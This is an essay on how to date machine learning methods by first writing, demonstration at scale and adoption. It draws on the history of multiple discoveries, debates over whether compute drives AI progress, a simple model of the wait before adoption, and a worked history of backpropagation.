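# When machine learning ideas are discovered and when they are adopted

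## When an idea is written down, when it is shown to work at scale, and when it spreads

Histories of machine learning usually give each method a single year, which often depends on what the historian chose to count. For example, Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced mixture of experts in a 1991 paper. In this design, a small gating network sends each input to a few of many specialised sub-networks. A Google team showed in 2017 that a very large version could beat the best translation systems of the day, but most leading language models adopted the design only in the mid-2020s.

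The discovery of mixture of experts can therefore reasonably be dated to 1991, 2017 or about 2025, depending on whether we count when the idea was written down, when it was shown to work at scale, or when it spread. The choice matters for explaining the timing of AI progress, because an explanation that fits 2025 may fail badly for 1991.

### Three dates and the rules for fixing them

- First writing: the earliest public document that states a method well enough for a skilled reader to build it.
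- Demonstration at scale: the first result in which the method beats the best alternative on a task the field cared about, with compute (the amount of calculation, explained below) that was large for its time.
- Adoption: the spread of the method, dated to the year when about half of the leading systems of its kind use it.
- Lag: the time between two of these three dates.

Vague early statements are the main difficulty in deciding when an idea was first written down. A remark that a machine might divide its work among specialists does not yet describe mixture of experts, because a reader could build many different things from it. Most methods were preceded by such remarks, and people read them generously once the method is famous. It is safer to ask what an engineer of the time could have built from the text alone.

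The word "public" also has a drawback, since it excludes notebooks, talks and internal reports even when they are earlier. Niehans (1992) gives an example in *Multiple Entdeckungen in der Wirtschaftstheorie*, a study of repeated discoveries in economics. Abba Lerner proved in a 1933 seminar paper that trade in goods can, under certain conditions, equalise wages between countries without any worker moving. He did not publish the paper and forgot about it, and Paul Samuelson announced the same theorem fifteen years later. Under the rule above, the later year counts. In machine learning, companies usually hold the unpublished paper. OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4, for instance, disclosed neither the model's design nor the compute used to train it. The public date of such work is only the latest date at which the idea could have been discovered.

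Secrecy makes the date of demonstration at scale uncertain in the same way. This date is also hard to determine because a method can meet one part of the definition years before the others. It may win on a toy problem that few people care about, or run at large scale but only match its rivals. The date is that of the first result that meets every part at once, judged by the tests researchers were competing on at the time.

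Some language models put experts in every second layer and ordinary components in the rest, so whether they count as using mixture-of-experts is a matter of judgement. Whether a method counts as adopted also depends on the comparison group, since it can be standard in language models and rare in image recognition. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, but applying it to every method makes the lags comparable. The estimates are probably accurate to within a year or two at best.

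### Older versions of the distinction

Economists have separated these stages for about a century. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished invention, which is making something new, from innovation, which is first putting it to commercial use. Textbooks add diffusion, its spread through the economy, as the third stage of his scheme. Schumpeter held that an invention has no economic effect until someone puts it into practice, and that this person is often not the inventor. Writing an idea down corresponds fairly well to invention, and adoption to diffusion. Demonstration at scale is a looser match for innovation, because a method can win a research contest years before anyone earns money from it.

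That scheme still allows invention to be a single moment. In "Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued that the discovery of a new kind of phenomenon has no such moment, using oxygen as his example. Carl Scheele was the first claimant to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the gas. Joseph Priestley collected it from heated red oxide of mercury, and took it for nitrous oxide in 1774 and for ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual in 1775. Chemists then believed that burning bodies gave off phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier described the gas in 1775 as air itself, only purer, and by 1777 had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere.

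Even 1777 is open to challenge. Lavoisier went on believing that oxygen gas formed when a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, by which time oxygen had long been a standard substance. Kuhn argues that discovering something new means recognising both that it exists and what it is, and that the second part takes time. Oxygen was undiscovered before 1774 and discovered by 1777 or shortly after, and any more exact date is arbitrary. The date can be imprecise even when there is only one claimant. Kuhn would say only that X-rays emerged in Würzburg between 8 November and 28 December 1895, the weeks in which Wilhelm Röntgen worked out what was making a screen glow. At least one other investigator had seen that glow before him without recognising that it was caused by something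 new.

Philosophers have since proposed several rival accounts of discovery. Duerr and Mills examine these in *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery* and then offer their own. Kuhn's argument applies only partly to machine learning. A method is a set of instructions with a publication date, whereas the understanding of oxygen has no such date. But learning what a method is good for can take decades, and the date of its demonstration at scale is an attempt to mark when people learned this.

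A separate problem arises when an early text contains an idea but makes little of it. The economist Don Patinkin faced this problem with John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936, which several other economists seemed to have anticipated. In *On the Relation between Keynesian Economics and the "Stockholm School"*, Patinkin (1979) first identified what was distinctive in Keynes's theory, which was that changes in output itself bring the economy into equilibrium. He then looked for this analysis in what four Swedish economists, Knut Wicksell, Erik Lindahl, Gunnar Myrdal and Bertil Ohlin, had written before 1934. He chose that cutoff because Keynes had the theory by the autumn of 1933 at the latest. Patinkin found no such analysis and concluded that the Swedes had not anticipated Keynes.

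Patinkin (1984), in *Anticipations of the General Theory?*, applied a stricter test to the Swedes and to the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, counting an idea as someone's discovery only if it was the central message of their work. He found that these economists had mostly worked on other problems, and that Keynes's problem was not central to their argument even where they addressed it. But according to a recollection in The New York Review of Books, Kalecki had taken a year's leave to write his own general theory when someone in Stockholm gave him Keynes's book. He kept reading in the hope that it would differ from the book he had meant to write, found that it was the same throughout, and spent three days in bed.

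The test is useful because it stops a historian from treating a stray remark as a discovery because of what other people later made of it. Backhaus (1997), in *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, objected that it ignores the sociology of knowledge, the study of how social conditions shape what people think. A group of German economists had developed and applied Keynesian theories before the *General Theory* appeared, then rejected parts of the book once they could read it. Their central message differed from Keynes's, so they don't count as discoverers under Patinkin's test.

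Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what the date is for. Patinkin's test suits a dispute about credit. If the question is whether the conditions of the early 1930s had put the idea within reach, Kalecki and the Germans are evidence that they had, whatever their books were mainly about. First writing, as defined above, requires the method to be on the page in usable form, which is stricter than a search for hints, but it allows the document to be mainly about something else, which is more lenient than Patinkin's test.

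### Multiples

A multiple is a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently, meaning that the later discoverer did not know of the earlier work or of its success. Familiar examples are the calculus of Newton and Leibniz and the theory of natural selection of Darwin and Wallace. If Patinkin was wrong about Kalecki, the *General Theory* is another example, with Kalecki as the other discoverer.

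The best-known early list of simultaneous discoveries comes from two sociologists, Ogburn and Thomas (1922), who collected 148 inventions and discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* that several people had made at about the same time. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, the cases run from 1420 to 1901 and came from biographies, letters and notebooks. The steamboat alone had five claimants, each supposedly its exclusive inventor. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that human ability stays roughly constant from one generation to the next, so the timing of inventions must depend on the accumulated stock of knowledge and technique, which does change. On this view, an invention will follow once its preconditions are in place, and no particular inventor is necessary. The list does not fully support this view. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a collection of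 striking cases proves that several people can make the same discovery independently, but not how often this happens, because nobody counted the ideas that arrived only once.

In 1961, the American sociologist of science Robert Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries with a single author are the ones that need explaining. Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

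Besides the lists, Merton supported this with the case of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other people made again. He also noted that scientists hurry to publish and quarrel over priority, which makes sense only if they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon. As the historian John Hedley Brooke puts the thesis, a singleton is merely a multiple that the first discoverer forestalled. Merton still left room for genius as a matter of speed, with one great scientist doing the work of a considerable number of lesser ones.

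The thesis is hard to refute because any discovery with one author can count as a race that ended early. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested it in *Is Science Inevitable?* using citation data from over 40 million articles, and supported Merton's core argument but not his statistical model. Niehans instead treated multiples as a by-product of bad communication. If everyone who might make a discovery learned of it as soon as it was made, nobody would make it twice. If the profession notices only two thirds of all discoveries, and somebody later repeats each one it overlooked, with the same odds of being noticed, then out of 729 discoveries, 486 happen once and 243 happen again. Of those 243, two thirds stop at two discoverers, two thirds of the remainder stop at three, and so on. Niehans compared the result with 264 multiples that Merton and Elinor Barber had counted.

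| Number of discoverers | Niehans's model | Merton and Barber's count |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 162 | 179 |
| Three | 54 | 51 |
| Four | 18 | 17 |
| Five | 6 | 6 |
| Six or more | 3 | 11 |

The fit is surprisingly close for such a crude model, which Niehans offered only as an illustration. It suggests that the number of multiples depends heavily on how well researchers read one another's work. It does not show that Merton was right, because the model assumes that somebody always repeats an overlooked discovery.

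A better test is an important idea that economists overlooked for a long time and nobody rediscovered, because early publicity cannot explain why it had only one discoverer. One of Niehans's candidates is a consistent model that Richard Cantillon built in the first half of the eighteenth century, which traced the price of every good back to the land needed to produce it. Economists ignored it, and none of them reinvented it. Another is the beginnings of game theory, which John von Neumann published in 1928 to no response. Niehans found no sign that anyone else was working along similar lines. A handful of cases from one discipline are too few to show how often this happens, but they are evidence against the claim that all discoveries are multiples in principle.

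The time between the discoveries also matters. Merton's definition covers both people who find the same thing in the same year and people who unknowingly repeat something decades old. Around half a dozen economists published the "golden rule" of saving in 1961 and 1962 or soon after, which suggests that the state of growth theory had made it easy to find. Hermann Gossen published his law of how a consumer divides income between goods in 1854, and William Stanley Jevons rediscovered it in 1871. That gap is mostly evidence that hardly anyone read Gossen's book, which had no chapters or table of contents.

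### Training compute

If ideas arrive when the inputs to research allow, people who forecast AI can predict progress from those inputs. They watch compute most closely, and on the compute-driven view, growth in compute determines when progress happens more than individual insight does.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than the total amount of computation.

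LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, read handwritten digits and had about 341,000 connections. Each connection needs one multiplication and one addition to process an image, so the whole network needs about 0.7 million FLOP. Working out how to correct the network afterwards takes roughly twice as many more, which brings the total to about 2 million per image. Training went through 60,000 images about 20 times, so it took around 2.5 trillion (2.5 × 10¹²) FLOP. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are near 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight trillion times as much, and the largest training runs since then have used more.

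Researchers can count operations in this way only when they know a model's design. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed the training achieved. The last factor is often a guess, and Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) frequently assumes 10 per cent. Its figures also cover only the final training run, because papers rarely report earlier failed attempts and trial versions. Leaving these out probably matters most for a new method, because much of the work of developing one is trial and error.

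Epoch AI studied more than 120 notable systems and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. Its later work estimates that compute at the frontier grows by a factor of four to five each year, which is close to the faster rate. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies compute by 64 and the faster rate by about a million. A ten-year delay between writing an idea down and showing that it works at scale therefore brought far less additional compute in the 1980s than it did after 2010.

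## What the compute-driven view predicts about each date

People hold the compute-driven view for at least three different reasons, and each reason applies to a different date.

- First writing: compute lets people have ideas. Researchers with faster machines run more experiments, see things nobody has seen before, and think of new methods as a result.
- Demonstration at scale: compute shows which ideas work. Researchers already have plenty of ideas, but can't tell the good ones from the bad ones until they can afford large tests.
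- Adoption: compute makes an idea worth using. Everyone may know that a method works, yet at small sizes it saves too little to repay the trouble of switching.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. If only the claim about adoption were true, cheaper compute would bring known methods into use sooner but would not produce new ones. The claims also partly conflict, since researchers with a large stock of untested ideas hardly need compute to find more.

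### Versions of the view

Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which make use of compute are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He argued that compute seems fixed over the few years of a research project, so the easiest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, and methods based on search or learning overtake the hand-built ones. His examples include the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, and the statistical speech recognisers that in the 1970s beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

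Sutton's examples are about which methods win, so they are relevant to when methods were demonstrated at scale and, less directly, to when they were adopted. He notes that statistics took decades to dominate language research after the early speech results. He says very little about when anyone first thought of the winning methods. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess by searching through moves and replies, 47 years before Kasparov lost.

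The computer scientist Sara Hooker gave a different account in 2020, which she called the hardware lottery. An idea wins this lottery when it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Engineers designed graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games and animation, but they turned out to be very good at the matrix multiplications in neural networks. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative for image recognition, include operations that run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Hooker's account also concerns demonstration and adoption, but it implies that counting FLOP is not enough to predict either, because the same number of operations can run quickly for one method and slowly for another.

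Fewer people argue that compute produces the ideas themselves. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, known for predicting that larger language models would keep improving, recalls in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* encountering this argument in the 2000s in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They held that enough computing power would lead people to discover a neural network design that matched the brain, and that AI research was more or less futile until then. Branwen at first thought it ludicrous that a supercomputer could produce the right algorithm.

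Branwen changed his mind, partly because of how he thinks discoveries are made. In his account, DeepMind's researchers tuned the settings of the game-playing system AlphaZero over many training runs and noticed that it improved as they removed more of its search procedure. Only a laboratory with enough compute to train many versions would have seen this. He says researchers rarely describe such accidents in their papers and instead present a neat story about insight. If he is right, the published record makes compute look less important to the origin of ideas than it was.

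Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* offers some indirect evidence. It lists three possible sources of better algorithms: theoretical insights that people can use at once, insights that are useful only on better hardware, and experiments that need a lot of compute. In several fields, including chess programs and software for solving logic problems, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. This would be a stranger coincidence if the algorithms came from pure theory than if better hardware also drove the gains from algorithms. But we can't tell from this whether hardware helped people find the algorithms or only made existing ones useful, and Epoch AI recommends accepting the conclusion only tentatively.

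Another possibility is that compute became the limit only recently. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalling that in about 2011 progress seemed to depend mainly on better algorithms, and that he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. For Karpathy, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 reversed this in 2020 by showing that a larger model would be better at many tasks. His recollection is better evidence of how research felt in 2011 than of what was holding it back, because only a year later the image recognition network AlexNet won a major contest with the help of two GPUs.

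### Whether new methods need large experiments

The most direct argument about these claims took place in discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which compared more than a hundred image recognition models from the previous decade. The paper estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Estimates like this are based on how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one's score.

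In a review of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that many of his colleagues had not taken the paper's result into account. He said they still assumed that compute drove most progress and therefore proposed pausing only the largest training runs. Wentworth thought that even a permanent ban on runs above the current size would at most roughly double the time to advanced AI, because researchers develop algorithms in many small runs that the ban would not cover.

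Branwen replied that the study could not support this, because it describes a period in which compute was growing quickly and cannot show what would have happened if growth had stopped. He said researchers had found the better algorithms through a great deal of trial and error, which itself takes compute, so algorithmic progress was "just 'compute' in a trenchcoat". He also argued that ideas had always been abundant, and that people learned which were good only when the compute became available. His example was the residual network, a design with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. It transformed the field in 2015, but people had published similar designs in the late 1980s. In his interview, Branwen says that the early version did work, but at too small a scale to matter, and that researchers then forgot it.

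Branwen's reply combines two claims that imply different dates for the first description of residual networks. If trial and error with large amounts of compute creates breakthroughs, that description should have come late. If the idea was already in print in the 1980s, compute was needed only to show that it mattered. Both claims could be true if the researchers of 2015 rediscovered the idea by experiment without knowing the old papers, but then compute would explain the rediscovery and not the first description. The example also depends on how closely the old shortcut connections resemble the new ones, a common difficulty with early statements of an idea.

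Wentworth answered that Branwen had missed his point about small runs. He said that people who improve language models mostly run small experiments and extrapolate from them, so they know quite well how a large run will perform by the time they pay for it. A third participant, apparently Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, partly agreed but wanted a more systematic analysis. He recalled that some techniques for storing a model's numbers with less precision had worked much better above a certain model size, though he could not find the reference. He added that frontier runs were growing so fast that even an experiment that was modest by comparison used a tremendous amount of compute.

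We can quantify Sevilla's point about the frontier. If frontier compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, which is within Epoch AI's estimated range, an experiment with one hundredth of the compute of today's largest run uses as much as the largest run did 3.3 years ago. An experiment with one ten-thousandth uses as much as the largest run did 6.5 years ago. So even researchers who run only small experiments can be doing things that nobody could have done a few years earlier.

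A commenter on Wentworth's 2023 post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* imagined that computers had stopped improving in about 2011, when a new high-end graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory. The commenter found it hard to believe that researchers would still have produced GPT-4, only at half the speed, and added that if small runs were enough, deep learning would have taken off long before GPUs became cheap enough for graduate students.

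This is a good argument against the idea that algorithms improve independently of hardware, but it does not refute what Wentworth said about a pause. He expected compute to keep getting cheaper during the ban, so researchers could run more small experiments every year. Branwen was describing a world where compute stagnates. They could both be right, because the price of a modest experiment and the size of the largest run are different quantities, though people usually call both "compute". The price probably matters more for when an idea is first written down, and the size of the largest run for when it is demonstrated at scale.

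### Simultaneous inventions and GPT-4

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a much broader argument than the image recognition study, which Besiroglu and Erdil also wrote. It claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they concluded that hastening full automation is better than delaying it.

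Barnett and his co-authors cite simultaneous invention as part of their evidence. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for making aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and his co-authors also quote Merton's thesis about multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person.

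Patent filings and first prototypes correspond to first writing, or come close to it. Like the older lists of multiples, they are some evidence that several people can come within reach of an invention at about the same time, but they don't show how often this happens. They also don't show how long telephones or jet engines took to spread. Compute played no part in these inventions, so they support the compute-driven view only if a lack of compute held back AI methods in the way that the missing precondition held back these inventions.

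The essay's example from AI concerns when a model was trained, rather than when an idea was discovered. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years later. But the model's main design, the transformer, was published in 2017. The two-year gap would be the same if the transformer had been published in 1990 or 2019, so it cannot show that compute determined when people had the idea.

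The gap is also weak evidence about demonstration at scale. Developers of the largest models use about as much compute as they can get, so the largest model of any year will have followed soon after that compute became available, even if better ideas could have achieved the same result with much less. It would be more informative to pick a method first, estimate the least compute needed to show its value, and then find out how long that amount had been affordable.

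Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replied to the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He accepts that new technologies often lead several people to the same next step, but denies that this settles which technologies a society develops or uses. Barnett and his co-authors include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations each came up with, but the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and never used them for transport. Drago is unconvinced by some historians' explanation that the Aztecs lacked suitable animals, because people can push carts themselves, and the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of using carts.

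In this report's terms, the wheel had something like a first writing in Mesoamerica but no adoption. Drago answers the objection that wheels eventually came into use there by saying that "diffusion is not the same as invention". The arrival of carts from Spain does not show that the Aztecs would have built them. The case is awkward for the claim that useful technologies always follow once they are possible. It is less of a problem for a claim about costs, because a cart may not have been worth building on steep ground without strong animals, though historians still disagree about this.

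Drago's remarks on AI itself are more damaging to the compute-driven view. He points to several choices that brought AI forward before it was profitable: Google published the transformer, donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. The investment boom followed. Wentworth's 2023 post attributes most of the growth in training compute up to 2018 to higher spending rather than cheaper chips. If investors buy more compute because a method has just impressed them, the growth of compute is partly a result of the method's success, and a chart of both rising together is not enough to establish which caused the other.

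He also complains that the essay's position is unfalsifiable. Its defenders can say that any technology people could have built but didn't was never decisively useful. Defenders of the compute-driven view can similarly say that any neglected idea was neglected because there was not yet enough compute. They can avoid this problem only by saying beforehand how much compute would be enough.

### A simple model of the wait before adoption

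The claim about adoption is the easiest to put into numbers. The model below is only an illustration, and all its inputs except the growth rate are invented.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Suppose that this gain grows with the size of the training run:

gain = (C / C₀)^a

Here C is the compute of the largest training runs, and C₀ is the amount at which the new and old methods do equally well. The exponent a sets how quickly the gain grows with compute. With a = 0.1, ten times as much compute raises the gain by about 26 per cent. If frontier compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, the gain t years after the frontier passes C₀ is 4.1^(at).

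Users switch once the gain exceeds some threshold s, which stands for the cost of new software, the risk of failed runs and the lack of experience with the method. Setting the gain equal to s and solving for t gives the wait:

t = ln(s) / (a ln 4.1)

| Exponent a | Wait if s = 2 | Wait if s = 5 | Wait if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 0.2 | 2.5 years | 5.7 years | 8.2 years |
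| 0.33 | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.9 years |

Measurements comparing the transformer with an older language-model design imply a result close to the last row, according to figures in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gains at today's largest sizes to methods whose advantage grows with scale in this way.

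The wait depends heavily on the growth rate. At the slower rate that held until about 2010, roughly 1.5 times a year, the wait for a = 0.1 and s = 2 is 17 years instead of 4.9, and for s = 10 it is 55 years. If compute governs adoption, lags should therefore have become much shorter after 2010. A test of this prediction has to include recent ideas that have not yet been adopted, because leaving them out makes recent lags look shorter than they are.

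The formula does not include the date a method is first written down. Suppose the frontier passes C₀ in 2015 and users switch in 2020. The lag from first writing to adoption is 30 years if someone wrote the method down in 1990 and six years if someone wrote it down in 2014, but adoption comes in 2020 either way. If nobody writes it down until 2023, users can adopt it immediately, because only the missing idea was holding them up. Adoption comes at the later of the first writing and the end of the wait, so compute determines the date only if the method has been written down by the time the wait ends.

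The compute-driven model leaves out differences between users. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Export controls had limited its Chinese developer's access to advanced chips. Its final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1, which did not use mixture of experts, took about 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek had less compute but probably also a lower threshold for adoption, since each GPU-hour saved was worth more to it. A shortage of compute can therefore speed up the adoption of an efficient method, although the formula alone suggests a delay.

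Gains that grow with compute may also affect when a method is first written down. Forethought points out that a method becomes easier to discover as its advantage increases, because even a clumsy version will beat a well-tuned rival. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient as the older design and a badly built one might still be 100 times as efficient, so someone would presumably notice the advantage. This is the most plausible way compute could lead to ideas, but it works only for methods whose gains grow.

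It also helps locate where Wentworth and Sevilla disagree. Suppose the smallest gain researchers can reliably detect is 20 per cent. With a = 0.1, they need a run of about six times C₀, which the frontier reaches 1.3 years after passing C₀. Experiments one hundredth the size of the frontier reach that scale 3.3 years after that, when users with a threshold of 2 are almost ready to switch. Small experiments would then be a poor way to find such methods early.

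A LessWrong reply to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that careful work could in principle predict a large gain at large scale from small experiments that show no gain, or even a loss. The advantage would have to grow smoothly with scale, so that researchers could see the trend before the advantage itself. The reply concedes that the unpublished methods of leading companies may be less predictable.

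### What would count against each claim

If compute lets people have ideas, they should write a method down soon after the relevant experiments become affordable, and independent discoverers should do so within a few years of one another. A method that somebody worked out with pen and paper counts against this view, as does one whose original experiments any university could have run ten years earlier. A single early text is compatible with the view, because compute may raise the discovery rate (the expected number of independent discoveries per year) from a low but nonzero level. It would be much stronger evidence against the view if people kept discovering the same method independently at a steady rate over several decades while compute grew a thousandfold.

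A demonstration at scale uses, by definition, an amount of compute that was large for its time, so its heavy use of compute is no evidence that compute was what had been missing. The relevant figure is the least compute that would have been enough, which later replications sometimes reveal. If that much compute had been available for more than five years, a reasonable allowance for people to notice an opportunity and act on it, something else was probably missing, such as data, software or another idea. Compute grows by a factor of about 1,200 in five years at the recent rate but only 8 at the rate before 2010, so a shortfall that would be trivial for a recent method can be decisive for an early one.

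The clearest evidence against the compute-driven view of adoption would be a method that spread quickly while its users' compute hardly changed, for instance after someone released free software for it. A method that the developers with the most compute adopted last would also count against it. Finding that a method gives the same percentage gain at every scale is not enough to refute the view, because saving a fifth of a $100 million training run pays for far more rewriting than saving a fifth of a $1,000 one.

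## Backpropagation, found several times between 1960 and 1986

Backpropagation is the standard procedure for training neural networks. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, so that a program can correct all of them together. Several people discovered it independently over a quarter of a century, during which computing became thousands of times cheaper. This makes it a good first test of whether compute enables discovery.

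### How it works

Each unit in a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a function. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams mostly used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden unit, and one output unit. The input is 1, the first weight (input to hidden) is 0.5, the second weight (hidden to output) is 2, and the correct output is 0.

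The forward pass computes the network's output. The hidden unit receives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which the logistic function turns into 0.622. The output unit receives 2 × 0.622 = 1.245, which the same function turns into 0.776. The error is half the squared difference between this output and the target of 0, or ½ × 0.776² = 0.301.

The backward pass works out how quickly the error would change if we changed each weight slightly. The chain rule of calculus gives the answer as a product of the effects along the way:

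- The error changes 0.776 times as fast as the output.
- The output changes 0.174 times as fast as the total the output unit receives, because the slope of the logistic function is output × (1 − output). Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.135, the output unit's error signal.
- That total changes 0.622 times as fast as the second weight, so the slope for the second weight is 0.135 × 0.622 = 0.084.
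- For the first weight, the error signal travels back through the second weight (× 2), the slope of the hidden unit (× 0.235) and the input (× 1), which gives 0.063.

The program then subtracts each slope, multiplied by a step size, from its weight. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.437 and 1.916. A new forward pass gives an output of 0.762 and an error of 0.290, slightly lower than before. Training repeats this thousands of times over many examples.

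The method is efficient because it computes the error signal of 0.135 once and uses it for both weights. In a large network, one backward pass gives the slope for every weight. The obvious alternative, changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network to measure the effect, takes a million extra runs for a million weights. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once built a learning machine that estimated its slopes one at a time, and it did not work.

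Nothing in the procedure is specific to neural networks. *Automatic Differentiation*, a 2015 survey, treats backpropagation as essentially a case of the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, which finds how the result of a computer program depends on all its inputs. But backpropagation requires every step to have a usable slope. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold has a slope of zero on either side of the jump and none at the jump itself, so no error signal can pass through it.

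### Who found it, and what they wanted it for

| Date | Discoverer | Problem | Was training neural networks the main point? | Did they know of earlier versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Henry Kelley | Finding the best flight path | No | He built on control theory |
| 1961 | Arthur Bryson | Allocating resources over several stages | No | Unclear, but he and Kelley shared a field |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Rounding errors in long calculations | No | No sign of it |
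| 1974 | Paul Werbos | Forecasting political change | It was his aim, but not his thesis topic | He had studied control theory |
| 1982 | Paul Werbos | Derivatives in models that run over time | It motivated the paper | He extended his own thesis |
| 1985 | David Parker | Machines that program themselves | Yes | Apparently not |
| 1985 | Yann LeCun | Learning in networks of threshold units | Yes | Apparently not |
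| 1985–86 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Learning what hidden units should represent | Yes | They knew of Parker and LeCun by September 1985, but not of Werbos |

Kelley and Bryson worked in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket. To find how a small change in the controls at each moment would affect the end of the flight, an engineer can work backwards from the end. If we replace the moments with layers and the controls with weights, the calculation becomes backpropagation. Liu argues in *backstory of backpropagation* that control theorists of the 1950s already had nearly everything they needed.

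The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber distinguishes the methods of the early 1960s more sharply from later backpropagation in his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022). The early methods passed derivatives from each stage to the one before it, and did not handle links that skip stages or reduce computation when most connections are missing. This difference matters a great deal for arbitrary computer programs, but less for a simple network in which each layer feeds only the next.

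Linnainmaa's version was fully general. According to Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Linnainmaa thought of it in 1970 in a park in Copenhagen. He wanted to know how much the rounding error in each step of a long calculation affected the result, and he found that he could compute all these effects in one backward sweep. He described this in a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, which included FORTRAN code, as Schmidhuber notes in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. The thesis was in Finnish, and Linnainmaa published some of the results in English only in 1976. He did not promote them as an efficient way to compute derivatives, and they attracted little interest until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

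Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, did have neural networks in mind. By his own account, he got the idea from Sigmund Freud's theory that emotional energy flows backwards along associations in the mind, and had turned it into equations by about 1971. It is less certain that he worked independently of the control theorists, because he had taken control theory as a minor subject, but they did not recognise the method when he showed it to them. Larry Ho, who wrote a 1969 textbook with Bryson that people sometimes cite as the origin of backpropagation, was on the committee that turned down Werbos's proposal for a course project.

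Werbos later simplified the idea so much that his thesis committee called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. The political scientist Karl Deutsch then offered him a forecasting problem. The standard statistical method ran too slowly, so Werbos used backpropagation to fit the model, and he received his doctorate in 1974. A 1978 article mentioned the method but omitted the appendix explaining it because of page limits. Most of these details come from a 1993 interview with Werbos, who had an obvious interest in the story.

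Sources disagree about what Werbos's 1974 thesis contained. Wikipedia's *Paul Werbos* credits it with the first description of training neural networks by backpropagation. Schmidhuber dates this application to 1982, and Liu describes the thesis as an exercise in political forecasting. The application to neural networks was therefore first written down in 1974 or 1982. The general algorithm was first written down in 1970 if Linnainmaa's Finnish master's thesis counts as a public document, and by 1976 at the latest. Under Patinkin's test, which counts only an author's central message, Kelley, Bryson and Linnainmaa would not qualify as discoverers, and Werbos might not.

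Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, worked out the method in 1982 by extending a known rule for networks without hidden units. Hinton told him that it would not work, mainly because training would get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though much better weights exist. Hinton then spent more than a year on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, and returned to backpropagation in what he called a moment of desperation. None of his ten students would program it, so he did it himself over a weekend.

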